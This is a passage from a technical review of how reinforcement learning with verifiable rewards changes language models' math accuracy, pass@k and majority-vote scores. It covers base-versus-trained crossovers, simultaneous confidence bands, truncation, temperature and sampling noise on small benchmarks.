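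Growing agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy in the run with true-answer rewards. Over 26 steps, the average share of parsed answers that matched the most common answer rose from 38% to 55%. The share of problems on which that answer was correct stayed between 32% and 40%, with no clear trend. Each step used different training problems, so these figures are noisy, but agreement grew steadily.

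### Looking for a reversal in published results

Average accuracy and consensus accuracy usually rise together. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on MATH problems, with 256 samples per problem. Average accuracy and consensus accuracy (maj@256) both improved significantly on the training problems and on MATH-500.

Two trained models can still rank differently on average accuracy and consensus accuracy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which use the same kind of reward but update the model differently. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scores each copy's answers, and moves the original toward the changes that scored best.

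After training on DeepScaleR with evolution strategies, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an average accuracy of 44.0% over four benchmarks outside math, compared with 45.6% after GRPO. But its average consensus score was higher than the GRPO model's with both 16 and 32 votes. Evolution strategies improved both scores over the starting model.

Ousherovitch and Tewari report similar differences. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, once with standard GRPO and once with the weights for a four-sample vote. The vote-trained model had a lower average (10.9% vs. 11.1%) but a higher maj@16 (23.0% vs. 19.2%). In a similar experiment with supervised training, the model trained for a 64-sample vote also had a lower average than the standard version (21.4% vs. 21.9%) and a higher maj@64 (24.9% vs. 23.9%). The standard errors of these averages are between 1.4 and 1.8 points, so neither drop is distinguishable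 from zero. Both experiments also compare two trained models, so they suggest that the training objective can shift the balance between the scores, but they don't show a base model's average falling as its consensus rises.

No one seems to have published a clear case of average and consensus accuracy moving in opposite directions between a base model and the same model after ordinary RLVR. The ten-problem examples show that this is possible, but the first works only if the correct answer loses the lead on more problems than it gains it during training. Lost leads seem especially likely in the run by Wilson and colleagues that rewarded votes, yet the correct answer took the lead on 13 hard problems there and lost it on three.

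## Whether the base model really overtakes the trained model at many samples

Reversals between average accuracy and pass@k are much easier to find in published papers. Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtake trained ones as k grows, while ProRL and AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 described trained models that solve new problems or stay ahead. Most of this evidence consists of two pass@k curves on one plot. Readers tend to take a crossover as a fact about the models, although a different set of problems or a higher token limit might have prevented it.

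### What a crossover has to show

A crossover is a gain and a loss on the same problems. The trained model must do better at some small k and worse at some larger k. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore studies one curve instead of two:

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

If there is a crossover, D(k) starts out positive and becomes negative.

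Separate error bars at each k can't establish that the base model overtakes the trained model. With 128 values of k on the plot, a reader has 128 chances to find one where the base model seems to be ahead, and each 95% error bar has a 5% chance of being wrong. Estimates for neighboring values, such as k = 60 and k = 61, also come from the same samples and are almost perfectly correlated, so a long stretch with the base model ahead may come from one unlucky choice of problems. Some papers instead show the variation between training runs, which doesn't measure how much the curve depends on the choice of problems.

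Yang's method starts with the difference between the two models on each problem, calculated with the Codex formula at every k. The average over problems is the estimate of D(k), and the spread between problems gives its standard error. The software then simulates how far the whole curve could be off. It draws one random number per problem and multiplies that problem's deviation from the average by the same number at every k, which preserves the correlation between neighboring values. It records the largest simulated error anywhere on the curve, measured in standard errors, and repeats this 4,000 times. If c is the value that 95% of these largest errors stay below, the simultaneous band is

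D(k) ± c × (standard error at k)

The band would contain the entire true curve in about 95% of repeated experiments. A crossover counts as supported if the whole band is above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. The band also gives a range for the first k at which the trained model falls behind.

In one comparison c was about 2.55, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary error bar. Treating the 128 values of k as unrelated tests would require about 3.5, which would make the error bars wide enough to hide many real crossovers. In a simulation based on one pair of models, that stricter approach detected a real loss about half as often as Yang's.

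### Nine public models

Yang first tested nine public RLVR models at token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. For six models, the estimated curves of the base and trained versions crossed at k between 25 and 74. For the other three, the trained model stayed ahead throughout.

Only one of the six crossovers met the criterion. For the SimpleRLZoo version of Qwen2.5-7B, the band was entirely below zero from k = 114, but by less than a tenth of a point. A related test of whether the trained model is behind at any k gave a p-value of 0.017, which was not significant at the threshold of 0.0125 after correcting for multiple tests.

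Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence that base models catch up. The curves for the 14B, 32B and Llama versions all crossed on the plot without meeting the criterion. Yang ran a new evaluation on different problems, with k up to 128 for these models, so the result doesn't overturn the original measurements at k = 1,024. But it shows that a visible crossing is weak evidence that the base model has overtaken the trained one, even with 1,000 problems.

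The failed tests also don't show that the trained models keep their lead. At k = 128, the trained 7B, 14B and 32B models trailed their base models by 2.5, 1.7 and 2.1 points, and the p-value for the 32B model was 0.050. For ProRL at a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang estimates that the test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one the data suggest.

### How the token limit changes the verdict

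Base models often write longer solutions than trained ones, so a tight token limit can lower the base model's score and hide a crossover. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits. The largest k was 256 at the middle limit and 64 at the other two.

| Token limit | Truncated samples, base / trained | D(1), in points | D at the largest k, in points | Crossover |
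|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 | Visible, unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 | Supported |

The trained model's lead at k = 1 shrank by more than half when the token limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000. A lab that tested only at 8,000 tokens would have reported a large gain with no loss at any k.

Truncation can also work against the trained model. On programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both improved pass@1, and the results did not support a crossover. A 2,000-token limit cut off 50% of the base model's samples and 61% to 82% of the trained models' samples. Under that limit, both trained models scored significantly below the base model at every k up to 64.

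Raising the token limit doesn't help if a model never stops writing. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its samples at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000, and its pass@1 stayed at 4.3%. The SimpleRLZoo version of this model was ahead by 26 points at k = 1 and 38 points at k = 128. Much of that lead may come from having learned to finish an answer, which is useful but is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

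### Two models that cross and two that don't

To reduce these problems, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, and fixed the analysis plan before sampling. Each model answered every problem 128 times with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The 1.5B models share one base model, and the 7B models share another. The last two columns count problems that only one model in each pair solved in 128 tries. The figures for the trained models are calculated from the published differences.

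| Trained model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | First loss | Only base solved | Only trained solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | k = 11 to 61 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | k = 12 to 63 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | None supported | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | None supported | 22 | 21 |

Both 1.5B models have supported crossovers, even after correction for multiple tests. For DeepScaleR, the band runs from +6.6 to +8.6 points at k = 1 and from −3.6 to −0.4 at k = 128. For ProRL, it runs from −3.6 to −0.5 at k = 128. The losses are real but small, at 21 and 22 problems out of 1,060, respectively. ProRL's result is some evidence against its developers' claim that long training expands what a model can solve, at least on these problems and with up to 128 samples.

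Neither 7B model clearly fell behind its base model. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a predecessor of the NVIDIA model discussed earlier, was ahead at every k, although its lead was statistically clear only up to k = 33. Skywork-OR1-7B ended level with its base model, even though its samples hit the token limit more often (7.6% compared with 2.8%), which should have made the base model more likely to overtake it.

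The remaining truncation doesn't explain the 1.5B crossovers. It affected 7.8% of the base model's samples and less than 1% of the trained models' samples, so removing it would probably help the base model. Yang also tested different assumptions about how many of the truncated base samples would have been correct if allowed to run longer. DeepScaleR's crossover remained supported for every assumed success rate up to 83%.

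The 7B models also had different training recipes, so their results don't establish that larger models avoid a crossover. The SimpleRLZoo models, which started from ordinary pretrained models, showed the opposite pattern in the earlier test. The 1.5B version stayed ahead of its base model, while the 7B version came closest to a supported crossover.

### Two problems that started out equal

The sharpening view suggests that training raises the success rate on easier problems and lowers it on the hardest ones. If difficulty alone determined the change, two problems with the same success rate before training should have similar rates afterward.

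Two AIME 2024 problems show that ProRL training can have opposite effects on problems the base model solves equally often. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 samples. After training, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 samples and the second in none. When Yang split the trained model's samples in half, the halves had 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem and none on the second. If the second problem's success rate had stayed at 14/128, the chance of 128 straight failures would have been less than one in a million.

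Training raised the average success rate on these two problems from 11% to 41%. But the base model solved both within 128 tries, while the trained model solved only one. Training can therefore greatly raise the average success rate and still lower pass@128 on the same problems.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training lowers the success rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%, and improving on another problem that was already nearly certain to be solved within 256 tries can't offset that loss. As with Models A and B earlier, pass@k is lower when success rates are spread more widely around the same average.

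Yang tested for this kind of spread in 20 comparisons, including some with code and some with models outside the Qwen family. In all of them, problems with equal base success rates had rates after training that varied more than sampling noise could explain. After allowing for the spread, Yang found that training raised success rates on hard problems on average, and that the losses came from a minority of those problems.

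### The problems that training lost

Yang calls a problem "locked" if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems, or 3.1% of the set. Without those problems, the trained models go from 2.0 and 2.1 points behind the base model at k = 128 to 1.2 and 1.1 points ahead. Part of this change is guaranteed, because the base model can't be ahead at k = 128 once every problem that only it solved is removed. As a more informative comparison, Yang instead removed an equal number of unlocked problems that the base model had found just as hard, and the base model still overtook both trained models.

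Some problems probably look locked only because of bad luck in sampling. If the base model solves a problem once in 128 samples and its true success rate is 1/128, another 128 samples from the same model will all fail 37% of the time. Among the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, ProRL failed to solve 44%, not much more than chance would produce, and DeepScaleR failed to solve 59%.

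Other evidence is harder to explain by chance. In the earlier test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens, 13 of 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 samples each, even though nearly half of those samples came from a run without the usual filter that removes the least likely tokens. In the 32,000-token tests, more than 99% of the samples on locked problems ended normally with a readable answer, and an audit found no correct answers that the checker had missed. The trained model's most common wrong answer made up a little over half of the samples on locked problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems it could still solve. On about half of the locked problems, the base model's most common wrong answer was the same.

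One locked problem has the answer 179/250. In its written reasoning, the trained model identified the overlapping regions that the correct answer must account for, but then discarded them and returned to a simpler calculation. It gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 samples.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution from the base model. With the first 128 tokens, none of 288 attempts reached the correct answer. The success rate was 2.3% with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096. The model's tendency to reach the wrong answer therefore doesn't depend only on how a solution begins.

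Some of the base model's rare successes may still be lucky guesses, although none of the 1,060 problems is multiple choice.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training up to 4,096 samples

Public models differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which part of training causes a loss. Yang therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways from the same pool of 8,000 problems. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. A fifth used supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 problems that had written solutions, training the model to reproduce them.

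The test covered 3,000 new problems. Every model answered each problem 256 times. On the 700 hardest, each model then produced 4,096 fresh samples.

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234, and at k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led it by 24 problems at k = 4,096. At k = 1, however, one GRPO model had gained 23 points and the supervised model had gained 12.

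The evidence for the GRPO crossovers is weaker than the matching curves suggest. Only the run with groups of eight had a supported crossover, first falling behind the base model between k = 95 and k = 791. At k = 4,096, the bands for all four GRPO models included zero. The supervised model had a statistically clear lead of 0.2 to 1.4 points, but truncation may have inflated it. These tests used a limit of 3,072 tokens, and in the earlier test of nine models, the same base model hit a similar limit in 12.8% of its samples.

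GRPO also made the answers much less varied. In 256 samples per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers, the supervised model 8.6, and the GRPO models about four. On one probability question, where the correct answer was a bound from Chebyshev's inequality, the base model was right once in 256 samples, the supervised model 39 times, and the GRPO models never. More than 80% of the GRPO models' answers were based on the normal distribution instead.

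The written solutions came from outside the model, so supervised training used information that GRPO didn't. The comparison supports the earlier argument that outside solutions can let a model solve more problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training algorithm.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) counted lost and gained problems in a similar way. They trained the same base model on MATH and compared the problems each version solved across five benchmarks, three of them AIME exams. GRPO lost 6.3% of problems and newly solved 5.4%. Their modified version, Flat-GRPO, lost 2.8% and newly solved 6.3%. At regular intervals, Flat-GRPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts performance most and calculates the training update from there. This favors parameters that still work well after small changes.

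GRPO's net loss of 0.9 points is too small to mean much, because a single AIME problem is worth about 0.7 points in the average over benchmarks. Flat-GRPO raised average pass@256 from 64.8% to 67.3%, with margins of error of 3.7 and 3.0 points, while pass@1 fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. A net change near zero can hide losses and gains on more than a tenth of the problems, which is the more useful finding.

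### Does every gain have a price?

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's model, a language model has a fixed set of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. Strategy j has weight w_j, the probability that the model picks it, and solves problem x with probability q_xj. The success rate on the problem is then

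p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj

Let f_j be strategy j's average success rate over all problems. Training multiplies strategy j's weight by exp(τf_j), where τ measures how long training has lasted, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight toward strategies with higher average success rates.

Suppose eight of ten problems can be solved only with algebra and the other two only with geometry, and the right approach works half the time. A base model that picks algebra 60% of the time and geometry 40% of the time succeeds on 30% of its attempts at the algebra problems and 20% of its attempts at the geometry problems. If training raises the share of algebra to 98%, those rates become 49% and 1%.

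| k | Base pass@k | Trained pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 78.2% |
| 8 | 92.0% | 81.2% |

Liu's first assumption, exclusive specialization, is that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems. Any change in the weights takes probability from at least one strategy, so the success rate falls on the problems that depend on it. Under this assumption, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder to solve.

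A crossover requires a second assumption, which Liu calls fine coverage, that the strategies for the hardest problems all have below-average success rates overall. Training then reduces the weight on all of them, so the lowest success rate on the benchmark falls further. At large enough k, the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures, so the base model must eventually overtake the trained one. The geometry problems in the example meet both conditions.

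The theorem stops applying when strategies overlap enough. If one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, moving all the weight to it hurts nothing. Even giving each strategy a problem on which it is the best isn't enough to guarantee a loss. Liu's counterexample has these success probabilities:

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
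| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Moving weight to the third strategy, 60% from the first and 40% from the second, leaves performance on problem 1 unchanged and improves it on the other two. No problem gets worse because the third strategy is nearly as good as the specialists on their own problems.

Liu also proves the result for strategies that aren't perfectly exclusive, under a demanding condition. If there are 101 strategies and each solves its special problems half the time, the condition requires that none of the other 100 solve those problems more than 0.25% of the time. If the hardest problems also have a strategy that does well overall, some problems may get worse without causing a crossover. If every problem had its own independent set of weights, ideal training would never lower a success rate.

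The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the success probabilities q_xj never change. Training might make the same strategy work more often by teaching the model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes or to finish before the token limit. It could also produce a combination of steps that the base model never used. The theorem covers neither case, so the abstract's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is broader than the proof supports.

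Liu did not test a language model, and Yang's results for the 7B models neither refute nor confirm the theorem. Both trained models failed to solve some problems their base models had solved, as the first part predicts, although some of those cases may be luck. The second part guarantees only a crossover at some large enough k, so it is compatible with a trained model's lead lasting to k = 128. To test the theorem properly, researchers would need to identify a model's strategies and check that each one is indispensable for some problem, which no one has done for these models.

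### Raising pass@1 and pass@k together

A trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k also appears in supervised fine-tuning, and there a simple method removed most of it. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked math solutions. As training continued, pass@1 kept rising while pass@k at larger k peaked early and then fell. The researchers took the parameters from an early point in training and from a later one, and averaged them:

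w = ½ w(early) + ½ w(late)

With a suitable mix, the combined model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one. It also did better under majority voting. GRPO improved accuracy more steadily, and with less data, when it started from the combined model.

Dang and colleagues explain the trade-off with an upper limit on expected pass@k. If ρ is the success rate on a randomly chosen problem, then for k of at least 2,

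expected pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − mean of ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

Longer fine-tuning raised the mean success rate but pushed the rates for individual problems toward 0 and 1, which increased the variance. Averaging the parameters raised the mean and lowered the variance. The formula gives only an upper bound, which can be far above the actual score. For the model described earlier that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the upper bound at k = 8 is 93.8%, while pass@8 is 50%.

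Weight averaging shows that pass@1 can rise without pass@k falling when researchers can change more than the strategy weights. It isn't a counterexample to Liu's theorem, because the training was supervised and averaging parameters differs from reweighting a fixed set of strategies.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tried to prevent the losses during reinforcement learning itself. When no sample in a group is correct, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, but updates on other problems still change the shared parameters and can make that problem's rare correct solutions less likely. This also helps explain how wrong answers on locked problems could spread without earning a reward. Wilson and colleagues likewise found that a problem's own samples have little influence on how the model's answers to it change.

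Zhou's remedy, per-problem base anchoring, draws eight samples from the base model for each training problem. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none are correct, the method replaces the GRPO update for that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. With eight samples, this protected about 70% of the problems. The table gives averages over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH.

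| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 60.8% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Zhou reports that anchoring reduced the number of lost problems with rare solutions from 654 to 91 on a separate set of 3,000 problems. Single runs with simpler remedies, such as stopping early or penalizing every departure from the base model, reached a pass@256 of about 70%.

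These results need an independent check. Zhou's first GRPO run lasted 1,000 updates, yet its pass@1 and pass@256 scores on Omni-MATH and MATH-500 match, to the decimal, the scores Yue and colleagues published for step 150 of their own run. Reusing published scores for the base model would be normal, but Zhou describes the trained model's scores as direct measurements, and a new training run would be very unlikely to reproduce all four. Zhou's appendix also lists about 201 lost problems overall, fewer than the 654 it reports for problems with rare solutions alone, though the two counts may come from different sets of problems.

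Zhou's theory also predicts that problems above a certain base success rate improve and problems below it get worse. Yang's two AIME problems don't fit this, because they had the same base rate and opposite outcomes. The rarity of correct samples can be one cause of the losses, but it doesn't fully determine which problems get worse.

Liu interprets Zhou's figures as support for the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this interpretation, ordinary GRPO traded one score for the other inefficiently, so anchoring could improve both, and the trained model would fall behind the base model at some k above 256. That may be true, but the data contain no sign of it, and the explanation is hard to test because one can always claim that the crossover happens at a larger k.

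### The choice of sampling temperature

The best temperature for the base model may not suit the trained one. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model was fairly stable. They used 0.6 for both because each did well there. They also compared the models with equally random output, which on AMC23 meant running the trained model at 0.9 and the base model at 0.6.

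Changing the temperature can shift pass@k by more than the crossovers in Yang's tests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measured a trained version of Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. The model's pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. That is a range of about three points, while the supported losses of the two 1.5B models were about two points.

The same experiment included a hybrid that samples from the base model where the two models agree and uses the trained model's most likely token where they disagree. It reached 67.5%, which suggests that a model can keep the useful effects of training while losing less variety. However, these samples were all limited to 8,192 tokens, and truncation may have affected the two methods differently.

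*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Polaris-4B-Preview, a trained model, with its base model, Qwen3-4B, on AIME 2025. With up to 128 samples at a single temperature, the base model narrowed the gap but never caught up. Pooling its samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4 raised its total to 27 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model solved. The two models failed on slightly different problems. The comparison was uneven because the base model sampled at a range of temperatures and the trained model at only one.

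Mixing temperatures may not be necessary if the single temperature is well chosen. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tested four models on coding, MATH-500 and questions about what characters in a story believe. Mixtures gained little over the best single temperature for each k. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on coding problems, the best single temperature beat an even mixture by 13.9% at k = 1 but by only 1.3% at k = 1,024. A poor choice of temperature can therefore distort pass@k much more at small k than at large k.

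Dang and colleagues found that sampling the fine-tuned model at higher temperatures raised pass@k but lowered average accuracy, and that its pass@k never reached the averaged model's level. A fair comparison would use each model's best temperature at each k, chosen on separate problems so that neither model benefits from a temperature that happens to suit the test problems. Yang used a temperature of 0.6 for both models in the 32,000-token tests, so it is unclear whether the 1.5B crossovers would still appear in such a comparison.

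## How small sample counts distort each score

The two crossovers that held up in Yang's tests were losses of about two points, which is less than one problem on one year's AIME. Running the same model on AIME twice with the same settings can easily change its score by more than that.

Luck affects a benchmark score in two ways. If evaluators draw only a few samples per problem, the model may get a problem right more or less often than its true success rate. If the benchmark has only a few problems, they may happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the first error.

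### How far an average can be off

Suppose a model solves each of 30 problems half the time. The standard error of its avg@k, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / (m × k))

With m = 30 problems and a probability p = 0.5 that each sample is correct, the standard error of avg@k is 9.1 percentage points at k = 1, 2.3 at k = 16, 1.6 at k = 32 and 1.1 at k = 64. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

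The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score. If two equally good models of this kind each get 16 samples per problem, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so their scores will differ by more than 6.3 points in about one comparison in 20.

Sampling error is largest when the model's success rate p is 0.5 on every problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores exactly 50% every time, so its score has no sampling error. The formula should therefore use the average of p(1 − p) over the problems, which shrinks as their success rates move toward 0 or 1. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to reason in short chunks, gives the formula with a single p for the whole benchmark. If that p is the benchmark's average accuracy, the formula overstates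 the error whenever success rates differ between problems.

Avg@12 can vary less than the single-p formula predicts. In *When Clipping Reverses Correction*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated Qwen3-4B eight times before training it, changing only the random seed and drawing 12 samples per problem each time. On AIME 2025, avg@12 had a mean of 64.5% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, whereas the formula predicts 2.5 points. On AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 1.3 points, compared with a prediction of 2.3.

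Aghajohari and colleagues measured how k affects avg@k by generating 512 answers to each AIME 2025 problem with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then picking k of them at random 5,000 times. The avg@16 scores varied by several points and avg@32 was still noisy, while the avg@128 scores were close together. They recommend using at least 64 samples per problem and reporting an error band. Their main results use avg@128, with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

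### Claimed gains over ten runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether published gains exceeded this kind of noise. They ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500, with one sample per problem in each run. They describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. Independent sampling on AIME's 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. The standard deviations in their main results go up to 8.9 points on AIME.

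They recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. They used ten to retest nine models that other groups had trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The table shows the gains of four trained models in percentage points, with standard errors calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Standard error | Gain on AIME 2025 | Standard error |
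|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | 2.3 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | 2.0 | +4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | 2.6 | +8.0 | 2.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and two other benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They concluded that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks.

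That verdict is a little harsh. STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times its standard error, which would count as significant if it were the only result. It is less convincing because nine models were tested on six benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues also argue that the reported gains fall within the range of the starting model's single runs. That test is too strict for a score averaged over ten runs, which varies only about a third as much as a score from a single run.

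Their results for reinforcement learning on base models were more positive. Three training methods gave significant gains over Qwen2.5 base models, especially on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, which have more problems than AIME.

### From these 30 problems to new ones

The standard errors in the table cover only the variation from sampling answers to the same problems. Another exam of the same kind may be easier or harder. If a model's success rates across 30 problems have a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of problems adds a standard error of 0.4/√30, or 7.3 percentage points, to any estimate of how the model would do on similar problems.

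| Samples per problem | Error on the same 30 problems, in points | Error for similar problems in general, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 |

Going from 16 samples to 64 halves the first error but leaves the second almost unchanged. The first column of errors is enough to support a claim only that a model did better on AIME 2025, but a claim that training improved competition math requires the second.

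Comparing two models on the same problems can reduce the second error, because a hard exam lowers both scores. If each model got its own 30 problems, the choice of problems would add an error of 10.3 points to the difference between their scores. If they share the problems and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9, this error drops to 3.3 points. It is 7.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 and stays at 10.3 points with no correlation.

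A paired comparison works best when training changes accuracy by a similar amount on every problem. It works less well when training raises accuracy on some problems and ruins it on others, as ProRL did with the two AIME problems that the base model solved equally often. Pairing also doesn't reduce sampling error, because the two models' samples are independent.

LIMR, one of the retested models, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 over its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but lost 0.9 points on AIME 2025. The sampling error of each figure is about 1.6 points, so the AIME 2024 gain is too large to be sampling noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret gaps like this between the two exams as overfitting to the older one.

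Overfitting is plausible, but the choice of problems could also explain much of the gap. If LIMR's gains varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.3, two exams would show gains at least this far apart about one time in six. The two other models in the retest with the same base had different results: Oat-Zero has a similar gap (gains of 7.3 and 0.1 points), while SimpleRL-Zoo gained 2.0 points on both exams. Oat-Zero's gap adds less evidence than it seems to, because Oat-Zero and LIMR were tested on the same two exams.

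### Settings that change the score

*Evaluation is All You Need* tested how much routine choices affect the scores of four R1-Distill models, using 64 samples per problem. Repeating the evaluation with identical settings changed six of the eight AIME scores by no more than 0.1 points, one by 0.4 and one by 1.4.

The researchers then changed one setting at a time. Public copies of AIME differ in how they describe the figures in the problems, and switching copies moved scores by up to 3.9 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it, or splitting the model across two processors, moved scores by less than 2 points. The researchers report that 67% of the processor comparisons differed by more than the identical rerun did, but this is a weak test because several reruns happened to match exactly. Two averages over 64 samples can easily differ by a point by chance, so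 only the largest effects of switching copies are clearly more than chance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger effects. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With ten runs per cluster, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of five equivalent clusters by 4 to 5 points, so the hardware may have had some effect, but less than the full 6 to 8 points.

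The formulas above also assume that the samples are independent, which depends on how the software uses seeds. *Evaluation is All You Need* tested what happens when one seed is reused for all 16 samples of each problem, repeating the test with 16 different seeds on three benchmarks. For the 1.5B model, the score stopped changing after the first sample in 37 of the 48 tests and after the second in the other 11, so the remaining samples added no information. A lab that reused seeds this way could report an "avg@16" score nearly as noisy as a single run.

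Samples within a run may also have been correlated in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. On 500 problems, independent sampling can't produce a standard deviation above about 2.2 points. Yet the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a standard deviation of 5.5 points on MATH-500 over three runs, and a small SimpleRL-Zoo model had 6.5. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but these figures are high enough to suggest correlation. Sharing a seed across problems is one possible cause.

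### Pass@k with only k samples

Pass@k is noisier than avg@k when the number of samples n equals k, because each problem then contributes only 0 or 1. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. Its true pass@32 is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 0.275. With 32 samples, the unbiased estimate is 0 in about 72% of evaluations and 1 in the rest, so each estimate is off by at least 0.275.

Some evaluators instead draw 32 times at random, with replacement, from the 32 samples, repeat this many times, and record how often a draw of 32 includes a correct answer. That fraction approaches 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, the biased shortcut described earlier, and can be very different from the result of drawing without replacement from the same data.

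| Correct samples out of 32 | Unbiased pass@32 | Pass@32 with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 |

The second method averages 0.185 over many evaluations of this problem, about a third below the true value. It looks more reasonable because it doesn't give a perfect score for one lucky sample, but it still gives 0 whenever all the samples are wrong, so nothing makes up for the lower scores.

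Drawing samples with replacement, as in the test by Aghajohari and colleagues, is harmless for avg@k because it doesn't change the expected average. Training software often reports a score such as "best@32" with no description of the calculation. Readers need to know whether the software draws with replacement before they can compare that score with a published pass@32.

Drawing more samples helps more than changing the formula. With n = 128, the unbiased estimate of pass@32 can take many values between 0 and 1, and its standard deviation on this problem falls from 0.45 to 0.21. On a benchmark of 30 such problems, the standard error falls from 8.2 points to 3.8.

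Huang and colleagues evaluated Qwen3-4B eight times. Across those evaluations, pass@12 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on AIME 2025 and 3.3 on AIME 2024. On the same samples, the standard deviation of pass@12 was about twice that of avg@12 for AIME 2025 and two and a half times for AIME 2024.

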